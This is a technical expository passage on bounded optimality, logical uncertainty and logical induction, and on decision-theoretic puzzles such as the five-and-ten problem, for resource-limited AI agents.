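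- *Metalevel rationality* means finding the best combination of computations and action for each decision. This nets 0.615, minus whatever it costs to find the combination.
- *Bounded optimality* means running the program that performs best among all those a given machine can run in a given environment. A program that simply contains the instruction "run ten steps, then follow the signal" nets 0.615 and has nothing else to work out.

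They think AI researchers had mostly designed calculatively rational programs and then tried to speed them up. They suspect, but don't claim to prove, that such programs are poor starting points for finding the best program.

### The definition

The formal definition separates the machine from the program. At each time step, the machine $M$ takes the program's internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. The machine can execute only a limited number of instructions per step, so the action is often to do nothing while the program is still computing. The machine and the program together determine everything the agent does, including when it pauses.

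Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average utility that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by how probable each environment is. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. The utility function expresses what the designer wants, and the program itself needn't represent it.

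Perfect rationality takes the same maximum, but over all conceivable behaviours. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour *feasible* if some program on the machine produces every action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which requires only that a program eventually produces the right output. For example, faultless chess is computable, but it is not feasible on a machine too slow to choose every move before the clock runs out.

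A best program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian don't say which.

### Handing the search to the designer

This definition ends the regress of deciding how long to deliberate, at least for the agent, which just runs its program. The program may still reason about its own reasoning, but the time this takes counts against its score like any other computation, so the best program does it only when the benefit outweighs the time spent.

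Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "rational action" makes sense for a bounded system. He argues that the question of what an agent should do when it can't calculate what it should do has no answer. We can only ask which configuration of the agent would do best on average over the decisions it will face. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* makes the related proposal that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer.

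The designer still has to find the program, which also takes computation. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the approach as moving the decision problem up one level. As with learning how much to think, the effort is worthwhile only if the agent will use the result often. A designer who expects 10,000 simulator problems, with a gain of 0.015 on each, would gain 150 in total and can spend up to that much on finding the best program.

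### A mail-sorting machine

Russell and Subramanian prove that a designer can find the best program for one simple kind of machine. Their example is a mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives.

The machine has a stock of recognition procedures. Each has a run time and a *quality*, which is the average reward for acting on its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time is up, the machine follows the best procedure it has finished. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

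- If the machine has a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.
- If every second of delay costs the same amount, it is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its run time.
- If the deadline is unpredictable but the machine notices when it arrives, the best program may run several procedures, starting with a quick, rough one and moving on to slower and more accurate ones.

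Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the procedures in order, it has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 until the seventh second, and an answer of quality 0.5 after that. The third procedure never finishes, and the average quality is 0.25. Running the five-second procedure alone also averages 0.25, so running the two-second procedure first doesn't improve the average. If the two-second procedure took one second instead, running it first would raise the average to 0.30.

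With many procedures, a designer can't try every list. Russell and Subramanian show that there is always a best list that runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. For 40 procedures, this still leaves about a trillion candidates, but the designer can find the best of them in roughly a million steps by filling in a table much like the one used in backward induction.

They tested the method on a simulated letter sorter with 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. The slower networks were more accurate. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. The sequence also lost less performance when the gaps between letters varied more, because it usually had an answer ready when the next letter came early. These figures depend on an assumed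 relation between run time and accuracy, so they illustrate the theory rather than measure the performance of a real sorting office.

### One program for every deadline

Finding the exact best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property that ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

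$$V^*(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and $V^*$ is the lowest value a program achieves in any environment of complexity $n$. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match the best worst-case performance of any rival. A program like this is worth having unless $k$ is enormous.

With this looser standard, a designer can build one program that copes with any deadline:

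1. Find the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on.
2. Run these programs one after another.
3. When the deadline arrives, act on the best result so far.

On a machine four times as fast, this *universal* program's result is always at least as good as any rival's on the original machine. Suppose a rival reaches some quality after *t* seconds. The next deadline in the doubling series is less than 2*t*, and the program for that deadline is at least as good as the rival. All the programs through that one take less than 4*t* seconds in total, so the faster machine finishes them within *t* seconds.

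In the example with three procedures, the universal program runs the two-second procedure twice and then the seven-second one. On the faster machine it averages 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. But on the original machine it would average only 0.16, because the seven-second procedure would finish after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline. So a designer who knows something about the deadlines should use that knowledge when choosing a program.

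The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop if delay makes its result less valuable but there is no deadline. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it an aspiration level, a quality at which it stops and acts. Simon studied this rule as satisficing. It can be part of a nearly optimal design, provided the designer sets the level correctly.

### Good programs that make bad choices

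Over a long stream of simulator problems at *c* = 0.006, the ten-step program does best on average. But in one problem out of eight it takes the long plan and gets nothing, although it could have discovered the bad ending by running 30 more steps.

Some choices look irrational even given what the agent could easily have noticed. For example, one simulation in a thousand might carry a visible mark showing that it will end badly, and checking for the mark might lower the payoff by 0.0006, a tenth as much as a simulator step does. On a marked simulation, the check would raise the average payoff from 0.39 to 0.60. Averaged over all simulations, that gain is only 0.00021, less than the 0.0006 lost by checking, so the best program doesn't check. On a marked simulation, it runs ten steps and then, a quarter of the time, takes a plan that the mark showed was certain to fail.

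Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to moral philosophers' shift from judging individual acts to judging general rules. They cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department selects its doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain human mistakes. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) applies bounded optimality to theories of human behaviour. *Resource-rational analysis* proposes a similar method and claims it can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

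Bounded optimality also predicts errors when the environment changes. Suppose the share of good endings in the simulator problem falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the signal is still right 75% of the time. A favourable signal now means only a 43% chance of a good ending, so the agent should ignore it. The program still takes the long plan after a favourable signal and nets 0.48 per problem, compared with 0.6 for taking the safe plan without thinking. In general, the program nets 0.39 + 0.45*g*, where *g* is the share of good endings, so it beats the safe plan only when *g* is above about 0.47.

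These errors would be systematic and would continue until someone replaced the program. The share of favourable signals falls from 50% to 35%, a drop that would be hard to miss after a hundred problems, but the program has no instruction to count them. Adding a counter would be a waste if the share never changed and might be essential if it often did, so the designer has to allow for possible changes in advance. If more than one problem in nine comes from the worse environment and the program can't tell which, running the ten steps does worse on average than always taking the safe plan.

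### Objections

Designers rarely know the best program. Russell and Subramanian proved optimality only for very simple agents, and they expect the strict standard to be difficult to meet when there are more possible programs. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider boundedly optimal agents hard to design in general. A designer can still use the definition to compare two programs, as with 0.615 against 0.6, but usually won't know how far the better one falls short of the best.

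Which program is best also depends on the machine. If the machine were 1.5 times as fast, *c* would fall to 0.004 and the ten-step program would no longer be the best. If a machine can hold only one program, that program is bounded-optimal whatever it does.

This is a serious problem for explanations of human behaviour, because researchers must decide which features of the brain belong to the machine and which to the program. Russell concedes that one needs to "make enough assumptions" to show that a human mistake comes from a well-designed program. Such an explanation is much more convincing if the researchers measured the brain's limits separately instead of choosing them to fit the mistake.

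The choice of environments matters just as much. Suppose the designer's set contains only one simulation, and that simulation ends well. Under the definition, the bounded-optimal program takes the long plan immediately and nets 1. The answer is built into the program, but nobody could find that program without running the simulation or being lucky. The definition is useful only if the designer scores programs over many simulations, weighted to reflect what she doesn't know. Her logical uncertainty is then implicit in those weights, and the theory doesn't explain how to choose them.

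Oesterheld and colleagues add that if payoffs depend on predictions of what the designer will choose, she can face the same contradictions as an agent that tries to reason perfectly about itself.

### How far training resembles the search

Training a neural network is in some ways like the designer's search for a program. The network's architecture fixes which programs are available, one for each setting of its numerical weights. Training searches for a setting that scores well on average over many examples, and nobody has to justify the network's individual outputs.

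Russell and Subramanian prove that, in a simple case, learning can produce a program close to the best one. The designer trains one procedure for each run time, estimates the quality of each, and arranges them in the sequence that looks best. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with its run time, and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the finished program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. But this requires a learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal procedure for each run time, and researchers have no comparable guarantee for large neural networks.

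Training usually improves a network through many small adjustments, which can miss the best program. A search might start with "take the safe plan", add or remove one simulator step at a time, and keep only changes that raise the average payoff. Like the myopic policy, this search would never reach ten steps, because the first step alone only lowers the payoff. It would also be stuck if it started at 40 steps, because stopping at 39 saves 0.006 but misses the ending. Neural network training adjusts many weights at once and has some randomness, so it can escape some of these traps, but it may still settle on a program far from the best.

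The training examples may also differ from the situations where the network is later used, which is the same problem the ten-step program had when good endings became rare. The training score also often leaves out how much computation the network uses. A language model trained to predict text, for example, gets no reward for using less computation. Designers can subtract a penalty for long reasoning, so that training also searches for a good rule for when to stop. That rule will suit the penalty they chose, which may not match how much delay matters to the system's users.

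## Probabilities for computations that have not been run

In the simulator problem, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the simulation will end well. Metareasoning assumes that the agent already has probabilities like this, and bounded optimality leaves them implicit in the designer's weights. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain why 0.5 is a sensible probability for a claim that 40 steps of computation would settle. Standard probability theory can't, because it requires the agent to give such a claim a probability of 0 or 1.

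### Why coherent probabilities require omniscience

Logicians call a set of probabilities for statements *coherent* if it obeys these rules:

- Every provable statement has a probability of 1.
- Every refutable statement has a probability of 0.
- If two statements provably can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

These rules imply the one behind logical omniscience, that B must be at least as probable as A if A implies B. Adding the cases in which B is true with A and without it gives

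$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A)$$

A coherent agent is certain of every theorem, even if nobody has found the proof. A simulation's program and starting state determine its ending, so "this simulation ends well" is either provable or refutable, and an agent that gives it a probability of 0.5 is incoherent.

Philosophers often defend coherence with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that is certain to lose it money. An agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the simulation ending well would pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it does. A bookmaker who had secretly run the simulation and seen a bad ending could sell the agent that ticket, and the agent would be certain to lose. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this defence sets too high a standard. To be safe from every such bookmaker, an agent would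 have to know every logical fact that a bookmaker might know.

No program can compute coherent probabilities for all the statements of a sufficiently rich language, however long it runs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities. Someone could then go through the statements one by one and keep either the statement or its negation, so that everything kept so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one choice always works, and they could find it by calculating both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one is clearly above zero. This would produce a computable set of answers to every question in arithmetic, consistent with the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

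Mercier and colleagues also show that some coherent probabilities are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each one. This property is weaker than computability, and it is the one Leike and Hutter require of a useful ideal. But no one can ever tell even whether the program's latest guess is too high or too low, and Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite reasoners. Statisticians also use methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows.

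The simulator problem is much easier than all of arithmetic. An agent can become coherent about a single simulation by running it, which uses resources worth 40*c*. It needs a probability between 0 and 1 only because those resources may be worth more than the answer.

### Earlier repairs

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone, as when a chess player analyses a move and loses confidence in it. The agent's probability in the simulator problem is dynamic in this sense because it changes from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25 after ten steps, but the concept doesn't determine any of these numbers.

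The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that B needn't be at least as probable as A until the agent has proved that A implies B. This allows the agent to be uncertain about how the simulation ends, but it equally allows a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object to such proposals in general because they relax the rule until the agent finds a proof, but don't specify what it should believe before then.

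Scientists face the same difficulty when they test a theory against facts they already have. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and physicists counted the explanation as strong evidence for the theory. But a coherent reasoner who is already certain of the anomaly can't become more confident in the theory by learning about the anomaly again. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this objection in 1980, and Daniel Garber named it the *problem of old evidence*. Garber answered that physicists had instead learned that the theory *implies* the anomaly. He treated the implication as a separate claim, which could have a probability between 0 and 1 until someone worked it out.

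Garber's approach suits a planner, who often knows the goal and the plan but not whether the plan leads to the goal. However, it doesn't determine how probable that implication should be before anyone has checked it. Eells later found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

Haim Gaifman, who first formalised coherence for logical statements in 1964, proposed a condition on the probabilities of general claims such as "this program never crashes, whatever its input". Under this condition, the probability of a general claim is the limit of the probabilities that it holds for the first 10 cases, the first 100 and so on. An agent would then become certain of a general claim as its checks came to cover every case. Mercier and colleagues show that, for arithmetic, a coherent reasoner that satisfies the condition must give probability 1 to every truth, including truths that have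 no proof. Such probabilities aren't limit computable, meaning that no program can produce estimates that converge to them. A computable theory of logical uncertainty therefore has to give up either Gaifman's condition or coherence in the limit.

A planner needs good probabilities for statements before they are proved. Being right eventually about every provable statement is easy, because a program could give every statement a probability of 0, search through all possible proofs, and change the probability to 1 whenever it found one. But a planner that used this program would treat every simulation it hadn't run as certain to fail.

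### A market in statements

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which weakens the Dutch book requirement so that the agent only has to avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers that compute efficiently. The theory treats the agent's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market.

A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell shares. It revises its prices once per round of computation, called a "day", and it can compute for longer on each successive day.

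Meanwhile, a *deductive process* slowly adds proven statements to a list. For example, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The simulation's ending will eventually appear on the list, but perhaps long after the agent has to choose a plan.

A *trader* is a program for profiting from bad prices. Each day it produces an order that depends on the prices so far, such as "buy more shares the further the price falls below 0.5". A trader is *efficiently computable* if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader can make money without working out which statements are true. For example, if shares in "this simulation ends well" cost 0.5 and shares in "this simulation ends badly" cost 0.3, a trader that buys one of each pays 0.8 and is certain to receive 1.

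The theory also has to value shares in statements that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every *plausible world*, an assignment of "true" or "false" to all statements that respects the meanings of words like "and" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list. Some plausible worlds are in fact impossible, but the list doesn't yet rule them out. Let $W(T_1 + \dots + T_n)$ be a trader's total profit in world $W$ after *n* days of trading. The trader *exploits* the market if the values

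$$\left\{\, W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader risks only a limited amount, while its possible winnings grow forever. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, and this requirement is the *logical induction criterion*.

The bookmaker who ran one simulation could still win 0.5 from a logical inductor, but only once. A trader would need an efficient method for repeatedly finding bad prices to exploit the inductor.

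Mercier and colleagues suggest that a computable theory might assign probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of statements that may contradict one another. They would require only that an agent can conclude B once it has learned A and learned that A implies B. Plausible worlds already play a similar role in logical induction. B is true in every plausible world once A and the implication are both on the list, but until then it may be false in some.

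### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm pools all efficiently computable traders into a single *trading firm* and sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

The firm lists traders by pairing every program with every time limit that is a polynomial in *n*, because no program can determine in general whether another program runs efficiently. If a program exceeds its limit or produces something other than a valid order, the firm treats its order as empty. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The *k*-th trader joins the firm on day *k*, which keeps each day's calculation finite.

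Next, the firm gives each trader a budget. A routine called the *budgeter* reduces an order if it could take the trader's total loss in any plausible world above some amount *b*. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every budget *b* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the *k*-th trader with budget *b* by $2^{-k-b}$. Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only

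$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

The *market maker* then sets the prices, given how the firm's order depends on them. Suppose the firm has two traders trading on the same statement, and the first has twice the second's weight. At price *p*, the first trader orders 0.5 − *p* shares and the second orders 0.8 − *p*, where a negative order means selling. At a price of 0.6, the first sells 0.1 shares and the second buys 0.2. The weighted orders cancel, so the market maker chooses 0.6. If the firm would buy at every price below 1, the market maker sets the price at 1, where no buyer can profit.

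With many statements, a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist for all of them at once. The theorem requires orders to change continuously with prices. If a trader bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price, the market maker would have no suitable price to set. A trader can approximate this rule with orders that shrink to zero as the price approaches 0.5.

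The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day *n* in any world. Over all days, the firm therefore gains less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

Suppose some efficiently computable trader could exploit these prices. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that trader's shares, and its other traders can lose at most 2 between them, so the firm's possible winnings would also grow without limit. But the firm gains less than 1 in total. So no such trader can exist, and the prices satisfy the criterion.

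AIXI also pools a vast number of programs, but each of those predicts everything the agent will observe. A trader can contribute a single correction, such as making two prices add up to 1, and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons their approach works.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues usually prove that logical inductors have a good property by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. They first use this method to show that the price of every statement converges. Suppose a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 0.2 each time. It must never own more than one share, because if it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, its possible losses would have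 no limit, even if it profited every time.

In the limit, the prices are also coherent. If the price of a proven statement stayed at 0.95, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 0.05 each time. Similar traders enforce the rules about refuted statements and statements that can't both be true. A logical inductor therefore approaches the kind of probabilities that Mercier and colleagues prove no program can compute.

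Prices can become accurate before proofs are found, which matters more to a planner because it can't wait for the limit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input, the only way to prove it may be to run the program, which might take one day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. A trader could buy a share in "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price on day *n* is below 0.95, wait for the program to finish, collect the profit and repeat. Since no efficiently computable trader can profit forever, the price of the *n*-th statement on day *n* must approach 1, even though the proof may be years away.

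Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a fellow mathematician who produced remarkable results, often without rigorous proofs. In their comparison, Hardy verifies enough of these to trust the next one before he can check it. A planner could similarly learn that its simulator never returns a negative battery charge, and expect the same of simulations it hasn't run.

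Prices also come to reflect relationships between statements. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which, the total of each group's seven prices approaches 3 over successive groups. In the simpler case of the two computers that run the same program, the price of "both print even" approaches the price of "the first prints even" over a long series of such programs. If the price of "the first prints even" is 0.5, the agent will then give "both print even" a probability close to 0.5, not the 0.25 it would get by treating the outputs as independent.

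### Where the 0.5 can come from

Logical induction explains the starting probability in the simulator problem through a result about statements that look random. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be statements that an efficient program can write down and that the deductive process will eventually settle. They are *pseudorandom with frequency p* if no efficient method can pick out an endless series of them in which the share of true statements differs from *p*. The method may use the market's prices and may give some statements more weight than others. Formally,

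$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\text{true}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p$$

for every such set of weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 with an infinite total, where $\text{true}(\varphi_i)$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day *n* then approaches *p*.

For the proof, suppose *p* is 0.5 but prices keep falling below 0.4. A trader buys one share when the price is below 0.4 and, to limit its risk, waits for the deductive process to settle that share before buying another. Its purchases are an efficient way of picking out statements, so about half of the shares must pay 1, and it gains at least 0.1 per share on average. Settling may be very slow, but the trader's profit still grows without limit.

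The theorem doesn't directly apply to an endless series of simulations that each take 40 steps. Traders can compute for longer every day, so a trader will soon be able to run all 40 steps and buy shares only in the simulations that end well, which would push prices toward 0 or 1. To prevent traders from finishing the simulations in time, the *n*-th simulation can run for $2^n$ steps instead, with the signal a quarter of the way through. By day 40, a full run takes about a trillion steps. If half of the simulations end well and no shortcut predicts which, the price on day *n* approaches 0.5.

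If the signal instead came after ten steps, however long the simulation was, traders could easily compute it. A more general version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from one statement to the next, so if nothing else helped predict the endings, the price would approach 0.75 after a favourable signal and 0.25 after an unfavourable one. A logical inductor would therefore start with the probability that the agent in the simulator problem reaches only after running ten steps.

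This also helps with the question of which simulations count as similar. The share of good endings may be 50% among all simulations but 70% among those that start with a full battery. If an efficient program can recognise these simulations, a trader could profit without limit if their price stayed at 0.5. The prices must therefore eventually reflect the difference, without anyone choosing the right class in advance. Savage's principle, that a reasoner should go by the rate at which similar claims are true, then follows from the criterion.

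The share of true statements in a sequence does not always settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence divided into groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each group are all true if a remote digit of π chosen for that group is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasonable probability for any single statement is about 0.5. But after a group of a billion true statements, a reasoner that gave each one 0.5 would appear badly calibrated, because nearly all the statements it had given that probability would have been true. A planner could have the same problem if thousands of its plans depended on one unfinished computation.

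Logical inductors still learn to assign these statements probabilities of about 0.5 if the digits really are hard to predict. The theorem for such cases covers only selections that spread their weight thinly enough for earlier statements to be settled before many more are added, which prevents one enormous group from dominating the count. Anyone checking the planner's record should likewise count the thousands of plans as roughly one test.

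### No computable deadline

None of these results tells the agent how long it must wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function could do so for every provable statement. Suppose there were a program *f* that took a statement and a margin of error ε, and returned a day after which the statement's price would always be above 1 − ε if the statement had a proof. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by running two searches at once:

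1. Look for a proof. If one turns up, the statement is provable.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day later than *f*'s deadline on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If one turns up, the statement isn't provable.

If the statement has a proof, the search for proofs will find it, and the search for low probabilities will find nothing. If it has no proof, its probability settles below 1, so the search for low probabilities eventually succeeds. Either way, one of the searches ends with the correct answer. But the statement could be "this program eventually halts", and Alan Turing proved that no program can answer every question of that kind. The function *f* therefore can't exist, assuming that the axioms are true of the whole numbers.

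The argument relies on the fact that the price of an unprovable statement can't approach 1. Suppose the price of a statement that can't be disproved approached 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit, and there would always be a plausible world in which each share paid a dollar. The trader would exploit the market, so the price can't approach 0. The negation of an unprovable statement can't be disproved, so the negation's price can't approach 0 and the statement's price can't approach 1.

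The halting argument doesn't rule out a deadline for simulations of known length, since anyone can settle those by running them. But Garrabrant and colleagues leave the speed of convergence open, and their algorithm seems hopelessly slow. To test one list of prices for 300 statements, the market maker would have to check the firm's profit under each of about $10^{90}$ combinations of true and false, and it might have to test many lists before it found a good one. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which inspired AIXI and is also useful mainly as an ideal.

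The theory also doesn't explain how an agent should choose what to think about. A courier cares whether one route is shorter than another, but nothing in a logical inductor gives that question priority over a fact about prime numbers. It has no equivalent of *c* either, so it can't determine whether ten steps of a simulation are worth running. Garrabrant and colleagues accept both limits. Metareasoning and logical induction each leave out what the other explains, but an agent can't simply combine them, because calculating the inductor's prices could take far more computation than the simulation. The agent would also need a decision rule to turn the prices into actions, which raises further problems.

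The theory also gives no clear account of how a particular discovery should change a belief. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs differ by less than a certain fixed number. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) ask how much this proof should raise our confidence in the conjecture. A logical inductor would assign the conjecture a probability before and after the proof, but they concede that the way it updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". A planner that relied on a logical inductor would therefore get little explanation of why its confidence in a plan had fallen.

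### One early, irreversible decision

The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone replaces all its prices on day 23 with zeros. The same is true for any finite number of days. Traders can make only a limited profit from those mistakes, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profit.

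Suppose an agent faces the simulator problem just once, on day 23, and must act without running any steps. One logical inductor may give the long plan a probability of 0.5 that day, while another gives it 0.99. An agent that uses the second will take the long plan and average 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the long plan's failure is irreversible, the agent can't benefit from the very good probabilities its inductor would have given by day one million.

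The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct offers only slightly more protection. Their proof implies that the *k*-th trader with budget *b* can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. For the tenth trader with a budget of 1, the limit is 6,144. If that trader gains 0.1 from each mispriced share, the limit allows more than 60,000 mistakes. Traders further down the list offer even weaker protection. If the firm lists traders in order of program length, one that needs 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, could be roughly $10^{30}$-th on the list, and the firm would ignore its orders until about day $10^{30}$.

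A designer could put promising traders at the top of the list, such as one that tracks how often similar simulations end well. This might greatly improve the early prices, but their quality would then depend on the designer's judgement of which traders are promising, and the criterion was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

Practice may also help. An agent might assign probabilities to the outcomes of thousands of small simulations, and see how they end, before it faces a high-stakes and irreversible choice. If the simulation that matters for that choice belongs to the same series, the probability the agent assigns to its outcome may well be accurate by then. But the agent can't calculate how much practice is enough, and the important case may differ from the practice cases in a way that no trader has yet had a chance to profit from. The argument for relying on these probabilities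 is therefore strongest for an agent that makes many similar decisions, learns how each one turns out, and can tolerate its early mistakes.

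## Choosing actions under logical uncertainty

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory recommends only calculating the digit, which doesn't help an agent that can't do so. An agent that assigns probability 0.5 to the digit being 1 would take the 0.6, because the digit's expected value is 0.5. A logical inductor, whose probabilities are the market prices described in the previous section, would eventually assign that probability to digits like this one.

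Oesterheld and colleagues report that taking probabilities from a logical inductor and maximising expected utility fails as a general theory of choice. The problem arises when a payoff depends on the agent's own program, because the agent's choice is then one of the facts it has to reason about. A digit of π, by contrast, is the same whatever the agent does and however it reasons.

### An offer that defeats omniscience

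The *Simplified Adversarial Offer* shows the difficulty most plainly. Suppose a deterministic, logically omniscient agent always takes the option it knows to be worth more. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the sure 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

- If its program picks the sure 0.5, the agent knows this, so it knows that the contrary option pays 1. It must therefore take the contrary option.
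- If its program picks the contrary option, the agent knows that this option pays 0. It must therefore take the sure 0.5.

Both cases end in contradiction, so no such agent exists. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but ordinary games can produce a similar paradox. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance.

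### Reasoning about an action one will not take

Demski and Garrabrant describe an even simpler choice that can go wrong. An agent that wants only money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. To compare them, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But if the agent knows its own program, it may already know which bill it will take. It then gives the other action a probability of 0, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that action divides 0 by 0.

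Using logical proof instead of probabilities can make things worse. Suppose the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". The agent can then reason as follows:

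1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because logicians count "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", it can also prove P.
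5. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would yield nothing, and this statement is true only because the agent takes the five. The proof contains no mistake, so thinking longer doesn't help.

This agent treats the two bills differently because it takes the ten by default. If it could search for any proof about the consequences of its actions, starting with the shortest, it would take the ten in this simple world. But misleading proofs like the one above can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent might find one of them first.

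If the agent were somewhat uncertain about its own choice, it would avoid the division by zero, but it might still reason badly. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a bad outcome from going right, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. If it keeps going left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

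A more promising fix is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't predict, so that its expectations come from experience. But this experience can also be misleading. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could conclude from random trials that stealing is worthwhile, even though no one would hire a guard whose program makes it steal as a rule.

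Giving up logical omniscience doesn't remove these problems by itself, because a limited agent may still be able to predict its own choice.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid asking what an untaken action would have led to by counting only the rewards that an agent actually receives. In their theory, the agent faces a long series of decisions. At each one, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that outputs a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. The agent might consider, for example, every hypothesis that runs within a certain time limit.

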